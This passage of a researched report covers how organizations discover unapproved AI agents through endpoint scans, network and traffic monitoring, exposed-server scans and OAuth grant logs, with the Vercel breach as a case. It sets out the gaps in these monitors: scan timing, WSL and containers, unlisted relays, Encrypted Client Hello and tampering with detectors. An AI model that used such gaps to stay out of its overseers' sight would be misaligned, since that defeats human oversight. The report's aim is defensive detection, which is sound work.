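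Agent Detector's perfect scores are uncertain because they come from only 12 agents and nine benign cases. Its true recall could be as low as 74%, and its false-alarm rate could be as high as 34%. These estimates also assume that the cases are a fair sample of real software, but the authors chose them to show where each detector fails. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a company with 5,000 laptops would send notices to 50 people who had done nothing wrong.

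The researchers also corrected two rules after seeing results from the same test. The first version wrongly flagged the loop that had inherited a model address. The next version missed all four agents whose providers share addresses with other websites, because it looked up the recorded names incorrectly. The researchers first blamed missing permissions, but a scan with administrator rights had the same gap. They say these five cases now show only that the corrections work. Excluding those cases, the detector found all eight remaining agents, which puts its recall between 63% and 100%.

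The definition of success is also generous, because it counts findings weaker than "probable agent". Agent Detector reported 10 of the 12 as probable agents. For the other two, its main finding was that a program was using a model, though in one case it also reported an automated browser. It gave the same kind of finding for the component that had no tools and was not an agent. If only "probable agent" findings count, recall falls to 83%, the same as for the any-process rule, but there are still no false alarms on the benign cases.

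When the five runs were repeated with administrator rights, the detector found 11 of the 12 agents, a recall of 92% (62–100%). It missed one that connected only some of the time. In a separate check on the real AI tools on the laptop, all nine results matched those of an inventory script, including one tool correctly reported as absent. But the script read much the same records as the detector, so it could have missed the same tools. Nobody has yet published results for Agent Detector across a company's laptops.

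### How timing affects a scan

In the experiment, each scan ran within seconds of an agent starting. An hourly scan may run much later, when the computer may no longer have the information needed to identify the connection.

Many model providers use content-delivery networks, whose servers handle traffic for many unrelated websites, so a server's address does not reveal which service a program is using. Windows temporarily stores the domain names it has looked up along with their addresses, and Agent Detector uses these records to identify the provider. But the records expire, and an agent that keeps its connection open does not need to look up the name again.

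Canale and Soulis measured this with agents connected to four such providers. They scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes and ran the test three times. Every agent stayed connected throughout, but the detector could not identify any of the connections after 295 seconds. It could identify connections to OpenAI for 55 seconds in the first test, 10 seconds in the second and not at all in the third. If an agent keeps one connection open for an hour and its name record lasts five minutes, a scan at a random moment has about an 8% chance of identifying it.

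Anthropic publishes an address range reserved for its service, so a scan can identify connections to it while they are open. How well a scan works therefore depends partly on which provider an employee uses.

Agents that keep closing their connections cause a different problem. The authors ran one that called a model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. They scanned it 40 times at random intervals and detected it 15 times, or 37.5% of the time. If five scans are independent, the chance that at least one detects it is

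1 − (25/40)⁵ ≈ 0.90, or about 90%.

Because 40 scans is a small sample, the rate for a single scan could be from 23% to 54%. The chance over five scans would then be about 73% to 98%.

Scans on a regular schedule are not independent if the agent also keeps a regular schedule. In the main experiment, which used the same agent, the scans came at nearly the same moments in every run. In the runs with administrator rights, all 15 scans missed the agent. If the scans were independent and each had a 37.5% chance of finding it, all 15 would miss it less than once in a thousand attempts. The paper attributes this result to timing. The agent closed its connection at about the moment of the third scan, so a difference of less than a second determined whether that scan caught it.

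Agent Detector could miss the sales analyst's script, which runs every 15 minutes, in the same way. Suppose the script connects to the model for 20 seconds each time, or 2.2% of the time. Agent Detector scans two minutes after the user logs in and then every hour. Because an hour is exactly four of the script's cycles, every scan that day falls at the same point in the cycle, so either all of them catch the script or none do. The chance of catching it that day is therefore still 2.2%, compared with about 16% for eight scans at random times.

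If the analyst logs in at a different time each morning, the hourly schedule has about a 36% chance of catching the script at least once in 20 working days, assuming the detector can identify the provider. The script starts no command shell, so if its provider shares addresses with other websites, the finding would have low confidence and trigger no warning.

Continuous recording removes the need to check at the right moment. Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool for Windows, can record each program start, network connection and name lookup, along with the process responsible. A security team could search these logs for programs that looked up a model provider and then started a shell. To find the sales script, it would have to search for the lookup alone, which would also return chat programs. The logs take up far more space than hourly reports and do not cover installed software or settings.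 Canale and Soulis recommend using both methods but did not test continuous recording.

### Agents that a computer scan misses

Some classes of agent are likely to escape even a well-timed scan:

- Agents that run entirely on a vendor's servers, such as cloud coding agents.
- Agents inside virtual machines, containers or the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux programs on a Windows computer. All four detectors missed the WSL agent in the experiment.
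- Agents that use an unlisted relay to reach their model. Agent Detector missed one of these in the experiment.
- Agents on personal devices and other computers that the organization does not manage.

Agent Detector is also not designed to catch people who deliberately hide an agent. An employee with administrator rights could interfere with the detector, so Canale and Soulis recommend an alert when a computer sends no report for more than a day. Missing reports also leave the search incomplete. If 1,700 of a company's 2,000 laptops reported this week, the results don't show whether the other 300 have agents.

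### Microsoft Defender's list of local agents

Organizations that use Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a commercial security product, may already have a list of the agents on their computers. In June 2026, *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) announced a preview feature that could find more than 20 types of local agent, including coding agents, desktop assistants and programs that run models. An October entry in Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists the feature for Windows and macOS, with discovery inside Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL) still in preview.

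For each agent, Defender's inventory shows the name, version, process, device and user, and when Defender first found it. It also shows any MCP servers Defender detects and the agent's auto-approve setting, which indicates whether the agent can act without asking the user each time. A security team can then check what the user's account has access to. Shteinberg gives the example of a ChatGPT desktop program linked to an Amazon cloud account, through which it could reach stored data and an encryption key.

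Microsoft counts each combination of a user, a device and a type of agent as one agent. A developer who runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop therefore has one entry, and using it on a desktop as well adds a second. This makes the total a poor measure of how many agents are working at any moment. Organizations that compare Defender's list with a staff register should first check that both count the same thing.

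According to Microsoft's instructions for the preview, the feature requires computers to have an eligible license and to run Defender's antivirus in active mode. Companies that rely on another vendor's endpoint security product cannot use it, as Miller (2026) points out in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*. In June, Miller, an independent analyst, called the list of supported tools "quite short" but thought it included those that most organizations would want to find.

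Defender's main limitation is that it looks only for supported products. Canale and Soulis found nothing in Microsoft's documentation about discovering agents that have no product name, so the sales analyst's script would probably not appear in the inventory. A security team could still search Defender's other logs for the script's connection to the model provider. The preview instructions also give no figures for how many supported agents Defender misses.

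### OpenClaw and the delay in updating catalogs

A catalog can list a product only after someone has noticed it and worked out how to recognize it. OpenClaw, a personal agent that can run commands and scripts and edit files, shows how long this can take. Cisco researchers warned about it on January 28, 2026, calling personal agents of this kind "a security nightmare". About three months later, on May 1, Microsoft (2026) announced that customers could find OpenClaw on Windows computers through Defender and Intune, Microsoft's device-management service. Microsoft planned to add other agents, including Claude Code.

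At the time, OpenClaw was the only agent that administrators could detect or block through Microsoft's "Shadow AI" page, and only on Windows devices enrolled in Intune. Microsoft's decision to start with OpenClaw suggests that companies were concerned about it by the spring, but doesn't show how many employees were using it. A company that relied on Microsoft's list would have had no entry for OpenClaw during the three months between the warning and the announcement.

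Smaller projects can take longer to add new agents. Agent Detector's catalog of November 9, 2026, did not include OpenClaw, more than nine months after Cisco's warning. Canale and Soulis explain that OpenClaw appeared after they had designed the catalog. Their detector could still report a running copy as a "probable agent" if the copy was connected to a known model and had started a shell. But the detector did not search for the files that OpenClaw would leave on a computer where it was installed but not running.

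Entries for older products also go out of date. An earlier version of the catalog reported leftovers of GitHub's command-line agent on a laptop where the agent was not installed, because GitHub's extension for VS Code had started using the same settings folder. The same version lacked one of Anthropic's two published address ranges. An organization that depends on a catalog should therefore check when the vendor last updated it, and add new products itself if the software allows.

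### What is on developers' computers

A search of developers' machines might find several AI coding tools in use by the same person. *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026), from the security company Snyk, reports that 43% of developers ran at least two such tools and 37% ran at least three. So only 6% ran exactly two, which suggests that developers who try a second tool tend to add more. Just over half of developers (50.8%) had at least one MCP server, and the top 1% of that group ran 13 or more at once.

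Snyk also looked for skills, which are files of instructions that change how an agent behaves, and found at least one on 22.8% of developers' machines. This figure comes from a separate group of companies helping Snyk develop a product. Those developers had an average of 18 skills each.

Because the data come from scans, they are better evidence of what is installed than a survey, which relies on people remembering and admitting what they use. But the scans did not cover a random sample of developers, and developers whose machines a security company scans may differ from others. The shares among accountants or nurses are probably much lower. SiliconANGLE (2026), which puts the number of environments at nearly 9,700, reports that Snyk used the figures to promote a product for controlling coding agents.

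The figures also do not show how many of these tools the companies did not know about, and the companies could have approved and listed all of them. Canale and Soulis write that the scan found MCP servers outside companies' central inventories, but Snyk says only that servers "may be" installed outside them.

In August, Snyk (2026) announced that most security programs could see only about a third of their organization's "real AI footprint". Snyk attributes this to security teams listing their models but leaving out other components, such as agent frameworks, MCP servers and databases. The missing two-thirds are mostly these other components, so the figure does not mean that companies miss two out of three agents, although Canale and Soulis cite it as evidence that most unapproved AI tools go unfound.

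Snyk's percentages can help a company check whether its own search is working. In a company with 200 developers, they would imply that about 86 have two or more AI coding tools and about 102 have an MCP server. If a scan finds MCP servers on only five developers' computers, the developers may be unusually cautious, but the company should first check that the scan covers the right folders. Agent Detector's tested catalog, for example, covers MCP settings in a user's profile but not those stored inside individual projects. The company could also check a few laptops by hand, with their users present, to see whether the scan missed anything.

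## Watching and scanning the network

A network monitor can record traffic all day, so it doesn't depend on a scan happening at the right moment. It can also pick up agents that a computer scan misses, such as those inside Windows Subsystem for Linux or on a server without security software. How much an organization learns depends on where it monitors the traffic between the agent and the model.

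### Following one call to a model

Suppose the sales analyst's laptop is in the office when the script finds a new customer message. Windows looks up the model provider's network address on the company's DNS server, which translates names into addresses. The laptop then connects to the provider through the company's web proxy, a server that forwards web traffic and logs it. The provider runs the model and adds the call to the account's usage log. Approved agents at the company might also go through a gateway.

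| Observer | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| DNS server | Provider's name, laptop's address, time | Whether the laptop went on to connect |
| Proxy that does not decrypt traffic | Provider's name, user or laptop, time, amount of data | The request and the program that sent it |
| Proxy that decrypts traffic | The same details and the full request | The program, unless the request identifies it |
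| Company gateway | Key, model, amount of text and often the request | Calls that bypass the gateway |
| Provider's usage log | Key, model, amount of text, time | The laptop, and often the employee |

The decrypted request is the best evidence that the script is an agent. It describes the tools for searching and changing customer records, and later requests contain the results of using them. Without decryption, the proxy records only that someone's laptop exchanged data with a model provider. The usage log belongs to the analyst's own account, so the company can't read it without the analyst's help.

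### Matching traffic against a catalog

Many companies already collect proxy and firewall logs. A cloud access security broker, a product that monitors and controls the use of cloud services, can search them. Microsoft's version, Defender for Cloud Apps, compares the logs with a catalog that held more than 31,000 apps in March 2025. An administrator can upload logs once for a snapshot or feed them in continuously. For each app it recognizes, the product can report the number of users, the number of IP addresses they used, and the amount of data exchanged.

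According to the documentation, the product by default "cannot discover apps that aren't in the catalog". Administrators can add a custom app by entering its domain names, or ask Microsoft to review an app, but someone has to notice the app first. An agent that uses an unlisted relay therefore appears in the raw logs but not in the list of discovered apps. If the security team has kept the old logs and later learns the relay's name, it can search them to see when the traffic began. It can also look for unlisted destinations that only one or two computers contact, especially at regular intervals or overnight.

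Providers often use one address for their chat website and another for requests from programs, which helps distinguish people chatting from software calling a model. In 2025, Netskope Threat Labs reported that 66% of organizations had users calling OpenAI's address for programs and 13% had users calling Anthropic's. Those programs could be agents or simpler tools, such as a mail summarizer.

In July 2026, Netskope, which sells network monitoring, reported that 75% of organizations used Claude Code and 58% used OpenAI's coding agent Codex, both up from less than 1% a year earlier. Netskope also found that 30% of people using AI at work used only personal apps, although that figure includes ordinary chatbots as well as agents.

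### Gateways and usage logs

Direct calls to AI providers are easier to interpret if a company requires all approved software to use its gateway, because only the gateway should then contact the providers' API addresses. If the firewall log shows a laptop contacting one of these addresses, the laptop is probably running something unapproved or something its owner has not yet moved to the gateway. The company still needs a list of provider addresses, and it has to account for approved products that cannot use the gateway.

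Blocking direct calls may bring some owners forward when their agents stop working. Others may switch to an unlisted relay or a phone connection, so it is worth recording direct calls for a few weeks before blocking them.

Organizations can find unknown agents among the calls that go through the gateway by checking the usage logs for each key. If a developer creates a key for a one-week test and it is still in use at 3 a.m. three months later, the developer may have left an agent running. If calls with that key suddenly start coming from a second computer, someone may have copied the agent. These signs are much harder to interpret when a whole department shares one key.

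The provider's log gives similar information about keys in the company's own account, including calls from outside the office, but it does not cover employees' personal accounts. A gateway can also remove traffic that would help identify a product. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code can send usage statistics and error reports separately from its requests to the model. Claude Code turns these off when a user signs in through Anthropic's gateway for Claude apps, so a monitor that identifies it by this traffic would miss it.

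### Microsoft's network-based agent discovery

Global Secure Access, a Microsoft service that inspects employees' internet traffic, has a feature for finding agents. Microsoft's June 2026 documentation describes the feature as a preview. Finding agents on a computer requires the Global Secure Access client, a policy that sends internet traffic through the service, and decryption of that traffic. The feature can also find agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for creating agents, if administrators connect the two products.

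Global Secure Access reports the user, device and process behind each agent's traffic, where the traffic goes and how much data it carries. Canale and Soulis point out that a network monitor alone cannot identify the process that opened a connection, so Global Secure Access presumably gets this information from its client on the computer. The client could also cover a laptop at home, which a monitor in the office would miss.

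The dashboard divides agents into "managed" and "shadow" and counts those new in the past seven days. An agent is managed if it is registered with Microsoft Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's system for giving agents their own identities. An agent that a manager approved but nobody registered would appear as a shadow agent. Microsoft's examples of shadow agents include OpenClaw and Ollama, but Ollama by itself only runs models, so the total may include software that has no agent loop.

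Microsoft promises to show "every agent reaching the internet" and says this works "without deploying anything new", which is true only for companies that already have the client on their computers. The promise to show every agent is hard to assess because the documentation does not explain how the service recognizes an agent or how many it misses. The service could find the sales script if it looks for tools in decrypted requests, but perhaps not if it relies on product names. Its stated coverage does not include agents on other vendors' servers or on computers without the client.

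### Classifying encrypted traffic

Decrypting employees' traffic is intrusive, so it would be useful to recognize agents without reading their requests. Encryption hides the content of a message but not its approximate size. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relationship as

size of encrypted data = size of original data + a constant.

A model's reply arrives in small pieces, and an observer can record the pattern of their sizes and the gaps between them. An agent may add a pause to this pattern while a tool runs, then a burst of data when the result arrives.

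Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, used traffic patterns in a system called AgentPrint. The agents they studied were custom versions of ChatGPT, known as GPTs. They wrote prompts to trigger each agent's main function and recorded the traffic between the user and the agent service. They then divided the traffic into short time slices, counted the packets and bytes in each slice, and trained a neural network on the counts.

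Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, collected 60,000 exchanges with models on their own server and 2,838 runs in which several agents worked together. Their classifier used only the time, size and direction of each packet. The two studies asked these questions:

| Study | What the classifier had to identify | Main result |
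|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Which of 50 known agents a person was using | F1 score of 0.866 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Which of five kinds of behavior an agent was showing | F1 score of 0.924 |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | Which of 10 models was answering | 97.7% balanced accuracy |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | Which of six kinds of prompt a user had sent | 76.7% accuracy |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | Which of 10 kinds of task a group of agents was doing | Up to 90.7% accuracy |

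An F1 score combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Balanced accuracy is the average recall across the possible answers.

Neither study tested whether a classifier could separate agents from other software, which an employer looking for unknown agents has to do first. AgentPrint's observer already knows that the traffic belongs to an agent service, and every run in the multi-agent test came from agents.

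The patterns also change with the setup. Pouryousef and colleagues trained a classifier on agents that communicated directly with one another and tested it on agents that worked through a central planner, and vice versa. Accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. Rewording prompts lowered accuracy at identifying models from 93.2% to 69.5%. A company might have to retrain its classifier whenever employees switched agent products.

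Websites can record pointer movements and scrolling, which a network monitor cannot. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) used these along with web requests to compare visits by people, agents and simpler bots. All four classifiers it tested correctly identified all 24 human visits in the test set. An employer could try this method on its own web applications to find browser agents, but 24 visits are too few to show that it would rarely mistake a person for an agent.

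### Why most alarms can be false

*Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class* (2026) tries to separate agents from other software so that a network can treat their traffic differently. Each run of its simulation generated 6,000 flows (a flow is the traffic of one connection). About 15% came from agents, and another 5% were falsely labeled as agent traffic. The simulation relied on assumptions about how agents behave, so real agents could be harder to recognize.

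Agents may also make up far less than 15% of the traffic on a real network, and the rarer they are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Suppose a company records 100,000 flows, 1% of them from agents. Its classifier flags 98% of agent flows (its sensitivity) and leaves 98% of other flows unflagged (its specificity).

| | From agents | From other software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 980 | 1,980 | 2,960 |
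| Not flagged | 20 | 97,020 | 97,040 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The share of alarms that are correct is

980 ÷ 2,960 ≈ 0.33, or about one in three.

About 90% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct if 15% of flows came from agents. Its specificity would have to rise to about 99.9% to achieve that when only 1% of flows come from agents.

Looking at several flows from the same program could help distinguish agents from other software. Of the 96 connections a program might make in a day, the classifier should flag about 94 if the program is an agent and about two if it is not. But this assumes that errors are independent. A classifier that mistakes one flow from a backup program for an agent's may make the same mistake every time the program runs.

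Organizations could also raise an alarm only when the classifier is very confident. McDonald and Bar Or projected that, for 17 of 28 models, this would identify 5–20% of conversations about money laundering with no false alarms, even if there were 10,000 other conversations for each one. Finding a small share of flows could be enough to discover an agent that makes many. However, the projection used fewer than 12,000 background questions per model, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate that would matter when the target conversations are so rare. It also concerned the topic of a conversation, and nobody has shown that the same approach would work for detecting agents.

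### What network monitoring misses

When a model runs on the same computer as the agent, the agent's requests to it don't cross the network, so network monitoring can't record them. Netskope still reports that 41% of organizations use Ollama, perhaps by detecting when employees download the program or its models. But a download doesn't show whether an agent is using the model. If the sales script switched to a local model, it would still contact the mail service and customer database, but that traffic could look like ordinary use of those services.

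An office monitor also misses a laptop on a home or phone connection unless the company routes the laptop's traffic through its own proxy or a similar service. It does not detect traffic between an agent on a vendor's servers and another cloud service. Netskope's MCP figures have a related gap because they cover only servers that agents reach over the internet.

Sometimes the monitor records the connection but can't identify the service. Many websites share addresses, so monitors often rely on the name that a program sends unencrypted when it starts a connection. Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), which became a proposed internet standard in March 2026, hides that name. Rescorla, Oku and colleagues (2026), in *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, describe how it works:

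1. The service publishes an encryption key, usually through DNS.
2. The program uses the key to encrypt the opening message that contains the real name.
3. It puts the encrypted message inside another one with a harmless public name, such as that of the hosting company.
4. The server decrypts the inner message and connects the program to the right service.

When a connection uses Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), which both the program and the service must support, an observer can see which hosting company the program contacted but may not know which customer's service received the connection. Rescorla and colleagues note that an ordinary DNS lookup or a distinctive IP address can still reveal the service, although programs can encrypt their lookups too. A company that manages its laptops can require them to use its own DNS server and proxy, so ECH is a bigger problem for a monitor that only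 watches traffic.

### Scanning for exposed servers

Organizations can also search for agent-related servers by sending requests to network addresses and checking the responses. This finds only programs that accept incoming connections, so it would miss the sales script, which only makes outgoing ones.

In the longest study of this kind, *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet's IPv4 addresses for Ollama servers almost every day for a year. They checked the port that Ollama normally uses and requested the version and list of models from each server that responded. Ollama has no built-in login. Its ordinary installation accepts connections only from the same computer, but its standard setup in Docker, a tool for running software in containers, can open it to the internet.

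The study found 16,059 exposed addresses on its last day, February 13, 2026, and 152,137 over the whole year. The yearly total can count the same server more than once, because a server's address can change. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, and 26.4% on only one. A weekly scan would have about a 14% chance of finding a server exposed for a single day. The study did not check whether any agents were using the models on these servers.

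Finding the servers' owners was harder. Xu and colleagues matched 99.5% of addresses to a network operator, but the operator was often a cloud company renting the server to someone else. They found a registered name for 43% of addresses, but only about half of those names led back to the same address. Many of the names belonged to hosting companies, and only 9% of all addresses had a custom name that might point to the server's owner. The researchers also tried to open an ordinary encrypted web connection to each address and succeeded for 14%. Such a connection could provide a certificate with further clues about the owner.

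Counts of MCP servers are less certain. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites registry counts of more than 21,000 servers reachable from the internet. It found that 91.8% of the servers it audited did not use OAuth to control access, and that 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared between scans about 72 hours apart. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) began its search with FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices. It notes that this approach can miss servers behind firewalls, on private networks or behind content-delivery networks.

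An organization scanning its own addresses has a much easier job, because its cloud and network records may show who runs each server. It can scan every day and include its internal network, which an outside search engine cannot reach. It still needs a complete list of its addresses, which won't include a server in a developer's personal cloud account.

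## Reading records of sign-ins and permissions

An agent that reads company mail or edits customer records needs permission from the service that holds the data. The service usually records that permission. An administrator can look up the record even if the agent runs on a laptop, in a personal cloud account or on a vendor's servers. The sales analyst's script has one permission for the shared inbox and another for the customer database.

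### From the consent screen to a stored token

Suppose the company keeps its mail in Google Workspace, Google's office suite for organizations. The script gets access in five steps:

1. The analyst registers the script with Google as an application. Google gives it a client ID, a string that identifies the application from then on.
2. The script opens a Google page in the browser and requests certain scopes. A scope is a named permission, such as reading all mail or editing calendar events.
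3. The analyst signs in, and a consent screen lists the scopes.
4. The analyst clicks "Allow". Google issues an access token, which works for a short time, and usually a refresh token, which the script can exchange for new access tokens.
5. The script stores both tokens and sends the access token with every request for mail.

After that, the script doesn't need a password or the analyst's attention. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) warns that such tokens can keep working after a user changes their password, so a password reset may not stop an agent, and someone has to revoke the grant.

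According to Google's *OAuth log events*, the administrator's log records the application's name and client ID, the scopes, the user, the date and time, and usually an IP address for each grant. In some of the more expensive editions, it also records the requests an application makes afterward, including their methods and response sizes. Google (2019) introduced these activity records so that administrators could see what applications did with their access, but no field in the log shows whether an application is an agent.

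A search of the log covers the past seven days unless the administrator changes the dates, and Trend Micro reports that many subscriptions keep the log for only six months by default. Administrators should therefore also check the list of applications that currently have access, which includes older grants. Microsoft documents similar audit events for its identity service, with separate entries for a user's consent and for access given to an application that isn't acting for a user.

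Each service records only the grants to its own data, so Google's log contains the script's access to the inbox but not to the customer database. A company may therefore have many logs to check. The average company connects 247 applications to the sign-in service Okta, according to Okta employees Grechko, Hennessey and Clinton in *Controlling Cross-App Data Sprawl in Google Workspace*. They call it naive to expect the makers of all those applications to offer controls as detailed as Google's.

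### From a list of grants to probable agents

A security analyst can start by grouping grants by client ID, which is more reliable than the application's name because developers can choose any name. Comparing the IDs with a catalog of AI products gives a first list of possible agents. Some will not be agents, since an employee may have connected ChatGPT to a file store only to ask questions about documents.

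The catalog will not find the sales script, because the script's client ID belongs to an application that the sales analyst registered. The model provider has no part in the grant, since the script collects the mail itself and then sends it to the model. The security team has to look for such scripts among the unfamiliar applications, especially those with a single user. Detection.FYI's rule *First Time Seen Google Workspace OAuth Login from Third-Party Application* raises an alert when a client ID first appears in an organization. It was written to catch attackers, but it could also catch new agents. It checks only grants that include a sign-in scope, so it would miss a script that requested access only to mail.

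Most unfamiliar applications will be harmless. Okta has blocked thousands of attempts by its own staff to connect applications to Google Workspace, and Grechko and colleagues report that the vast majority involved scripts employees had written to extend Google Sheets or Calendar. The grant does not show whether such a script uses a model, so someone has to ask its owner.

The order in which to ask depends on what each application can reach. A short list might look like this:

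| Application | Users | Access | Last active | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inbox helper" (the sales script) | 1 | Read all mail in the account | 9 minutes ago | High: unknown maker, active, customer data |
| AI office assistant | 1, an administrator | Read and change all mail and files | 5 months ago | High: an administrator's account and very broad access |
| ChatGPT | 140 | Read all files | Today | Medium: known maker, many users to ask |
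| AI meeting planner | 60 | Edit calendars | Today | Low: narrow access |

SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight* (2026) reports different advice from the security company Reco, which recommends starting with grants that show at least 60 days of activity. That prioritizes agents people have come to rely on. But the administrator's office assistant would rank near the bottom if it stopped being active after a week, even though its token might still give access to every file in the account.

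Google's *Monitor & restrict data access* warns that users can grant the same access again after an administrator revokes it. Administrators can set an alert for this or restrict high-risk scopes. Okta's security team refuses new applications by default and tells the employee how to request a review. Each request gives the team a name and a business reason, which a log of successful grants would not.

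### Okta's browser plugin and connectors

Okta also sells a product that collects this information across services. Okta's *AI agents* describes two methods: a Chrome browser plugin called Secure Access Monitor, which records grants as a company's employees make them, and a set of connectors that read lists of agents from business applications the company manages.

The plugin records details of each grant, such as its web address, scopes and client ID. In Okta's June 2026 version, it sends these details in batches, after ten grants or one hour. Okta then labels the grants that appear to involve AI. Okta's *Discover shadow AI agents using the SAM plugin* tells administrators to filter by that label and check which application requested access, which one holds the data, and when the connection first and last appeared. If a grant looks suspicious, administrators contact the user and then either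 register the agent or take steps such as revoking its access.

The plugin's main advantage over Google's log is that it covers grants to services whose own logs the company can't read. Its main weakness is that it requires a managed copy of Chrome enrolled in Google's management service, according to Okta's *Set up the Secure Access Monitor plugin for Google Chrome*, so it misses grants that employees approve in Firefox, on a personal phone or on a home computer. It presumably also misses grants made before it was installed, because it records them as they happen. If the sales analyst approved the script in March and the company installed the plugin in June, the script would not appear in the plugin's records until the analyst approved it again. Recording what employees do in their browsers also raises privacy questions.

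Connectors do not depend on the browser or on when someone created the agent. They show an agent's owner, status and permissions, but only if it was built on a platform that Okta supports. Okta's *AI agent discovery in ISPM* lists one such platform, Salesforce's Agentforce, while a 2026 announcement from Okta also names Microsoft Copilot Studio and Amazon Bedrock. A company should check which of these work with its subscription before it concludes from an empty list that it has no agents on them. Connectors would not find the sales script, because the analyst built it on a laptop.

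Okta's instructions include no figures for how many grants the plugin misses or how often the AI label is wrong. A company could test both by having a few volunteers approve known applications, including a homemade one, then checking which appear and which are labeled as AI.

### Reco's count of unapproved AI tools

Reco, which also sells software for finding AI tools, has published figures from its customers' systems. *The State of Agent Security 2026* (2026) reports that four in five AI tools had no IT oversight and that small and midsize firms had 414 unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees. By contrast, 79% of ordinary cloud applications were authorized.

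Neither figure is a count of agents. SC Media notes that Reco's AI tools include browser extensions and MCP servers, so an extension that corrects grammar could count as much as an agent with access to the whole customer database. "No oversight" also seems to mean "no approval". *Four in five AI tools lack IT oversight, Reco finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that IT or security had approved only 20% of the tools. The security team may have known about some of the other 80%, and Reco's software had found all of them.

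Lagonsin describes the sample as 62 large enterprises in finance, healthcare, retail and telecommunications. The figure of 414 for small firms cannot come from that sample, and Reco does not explain its source in the summary. Muncaster (2026) calls the figure an estimate in *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds*.

The meaning of 414 also depends on whether Reco counted installations or different products. If it counted products, a small firm can have a high rate simply because it has few employees. A firm with 50 employees and 21 unapproved products has a rate of 420 per 1,000, but if twenty such firms merged and all used the same 21 products, the new company's rate would be only 21. Reco's figures suggest that companies approve AI tools much less often than other software, but a company with 1,000 employees should not expect to find 414 unapproved agents.

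### The Vercel breach

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for developers, disclosed a breach in April 2026 that began with an employee's use of an AI tool from a small company called Context.ai. In June 2025, according to its *Security Update* (2026), Context.ai had released an office suite in which AI agents helped make documents and could act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, but Vercel's Google Workspace settings appear to have let the employee grant this access on their own.

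Around February 2026, malware that steals passwords and tokens infected a Context.ai employee's computer. Trend Micro repeats a report that the employee had downloaded cheating scripts for the game Roblox. In March, an attacker used the stolen credentials to enter Context.ai's Amazon cloud account. Context.ai noticed the intrusion and shut the account down, but only realized that the attacker had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens when Vercel contacted it.

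The attacker used one of those tokens to get into the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account, then the employee's Vercel account, and then Vercel's internal systems. There the attacker read some customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program loads when it starts and often contain passwords and keys for other services. Vercel let customers mark these values as sensitive, and the attacker read ones that customers had not marked. One customer said that OpenAI had warned them about a leaked key that existed only in Vercel on April 10, nine days before Vercel announced the breach.

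Vercel (2026) confirms that the attack started with the compromise of Context.ai and went through the employee's Google Workspace account. The description of the "Allow All" grant comes from Context.ai, which has an interest in pointing to Vercel's settings. Vercel published the client ID of the Context.ai application so that other organizations could search for it, and warned that the compromise might affect hundreds of users. Vercel closed the incident on October 16.

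A review of Vercel's grants before March would have listed the application, its client ID, the employee's name and the scopes, if the employee had signed up by then. The reviewer would have had good reason to question the grant, because Vercel had no contract with Context.ai and the access was extremely broad. Revoking the grant would have made the stolen token useless. If the employee had signed up in the summer of 2025, the original log entry might have expired by March, but the application would still have been listed among those with access.

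The review would not have revealed the malware at Context.ai. Neither company blamed an agent for the breach in its statement. The attacker used access that the employee had given to an agent product, and that access would have been just as dangerous if the employee had tried the product once and forgotten it.

### Watching what happens after the grant

The stolen token worked under the employee's original grant, so the list of grants looked the same before and after the theft. The list also stays the same when an employee uses an existing connection for a new job. Someone might connect Claude to the company's files to summarize one contract, then six months later use the same connection for an agent that reads every contract each night. Other agents could use that connection too.

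*The Legacy OAuth Detection Model Doesn't Survive AI Agents* (Agrawal, 2026) argues that OAuth grants are a weaker guide to what an agent does than to what ordinary software does. A program for signing PDFs does roughly the same thing every day, so its maker and permissions are a fair guide to its behavior. An agent with the same permission to read files may read any of them, depending on its instructions and what it finds in the files. Two employees may also have connected different tools to the same desktop product, and the OAuth log does not show that difference.

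Google's log records different names and client IDs for a grant to ChatGPT and one to a PDF signing program, so Agrawal goes too far in calling them "the same line". An organization can use these entries to find out that someone has connected ChatGPT, but not how many agents use the connection or what those agents do.

Agrawal recommends also monitoring what an application does after it is granted access. Warning signs include a burst of reads across unrelated files, a search for terms from a document the application has just opened, and access to material outside the user's normal work. Agrawal's employer, Material Security, sells a product that looks for such behavior, and the article gives no figures for the product's accuracy. An employee preparing for an audit could produce the same signs by asking an approved assistant to collect files from several departments.

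The sales script would be fairly easy to notice in an activity log because its client ID would appear every fifteen minutes while the laptop was on, even during lunch. But an ordinary program that copies new mail to an archive could produce the same pattern. The edits in the customer database a few seconds later would be better evidence, but they are in another service's log.

Activity is also a poor way to tell one agent from another. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of technical standards, points out that an agent may act differently when it receives the same prompt twice, so its behavior cannot serve as its identity. A company can't use this method for Google data unless its edition of Google Workspace records activity.

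### Service accounts, API keys and borrowed sessions

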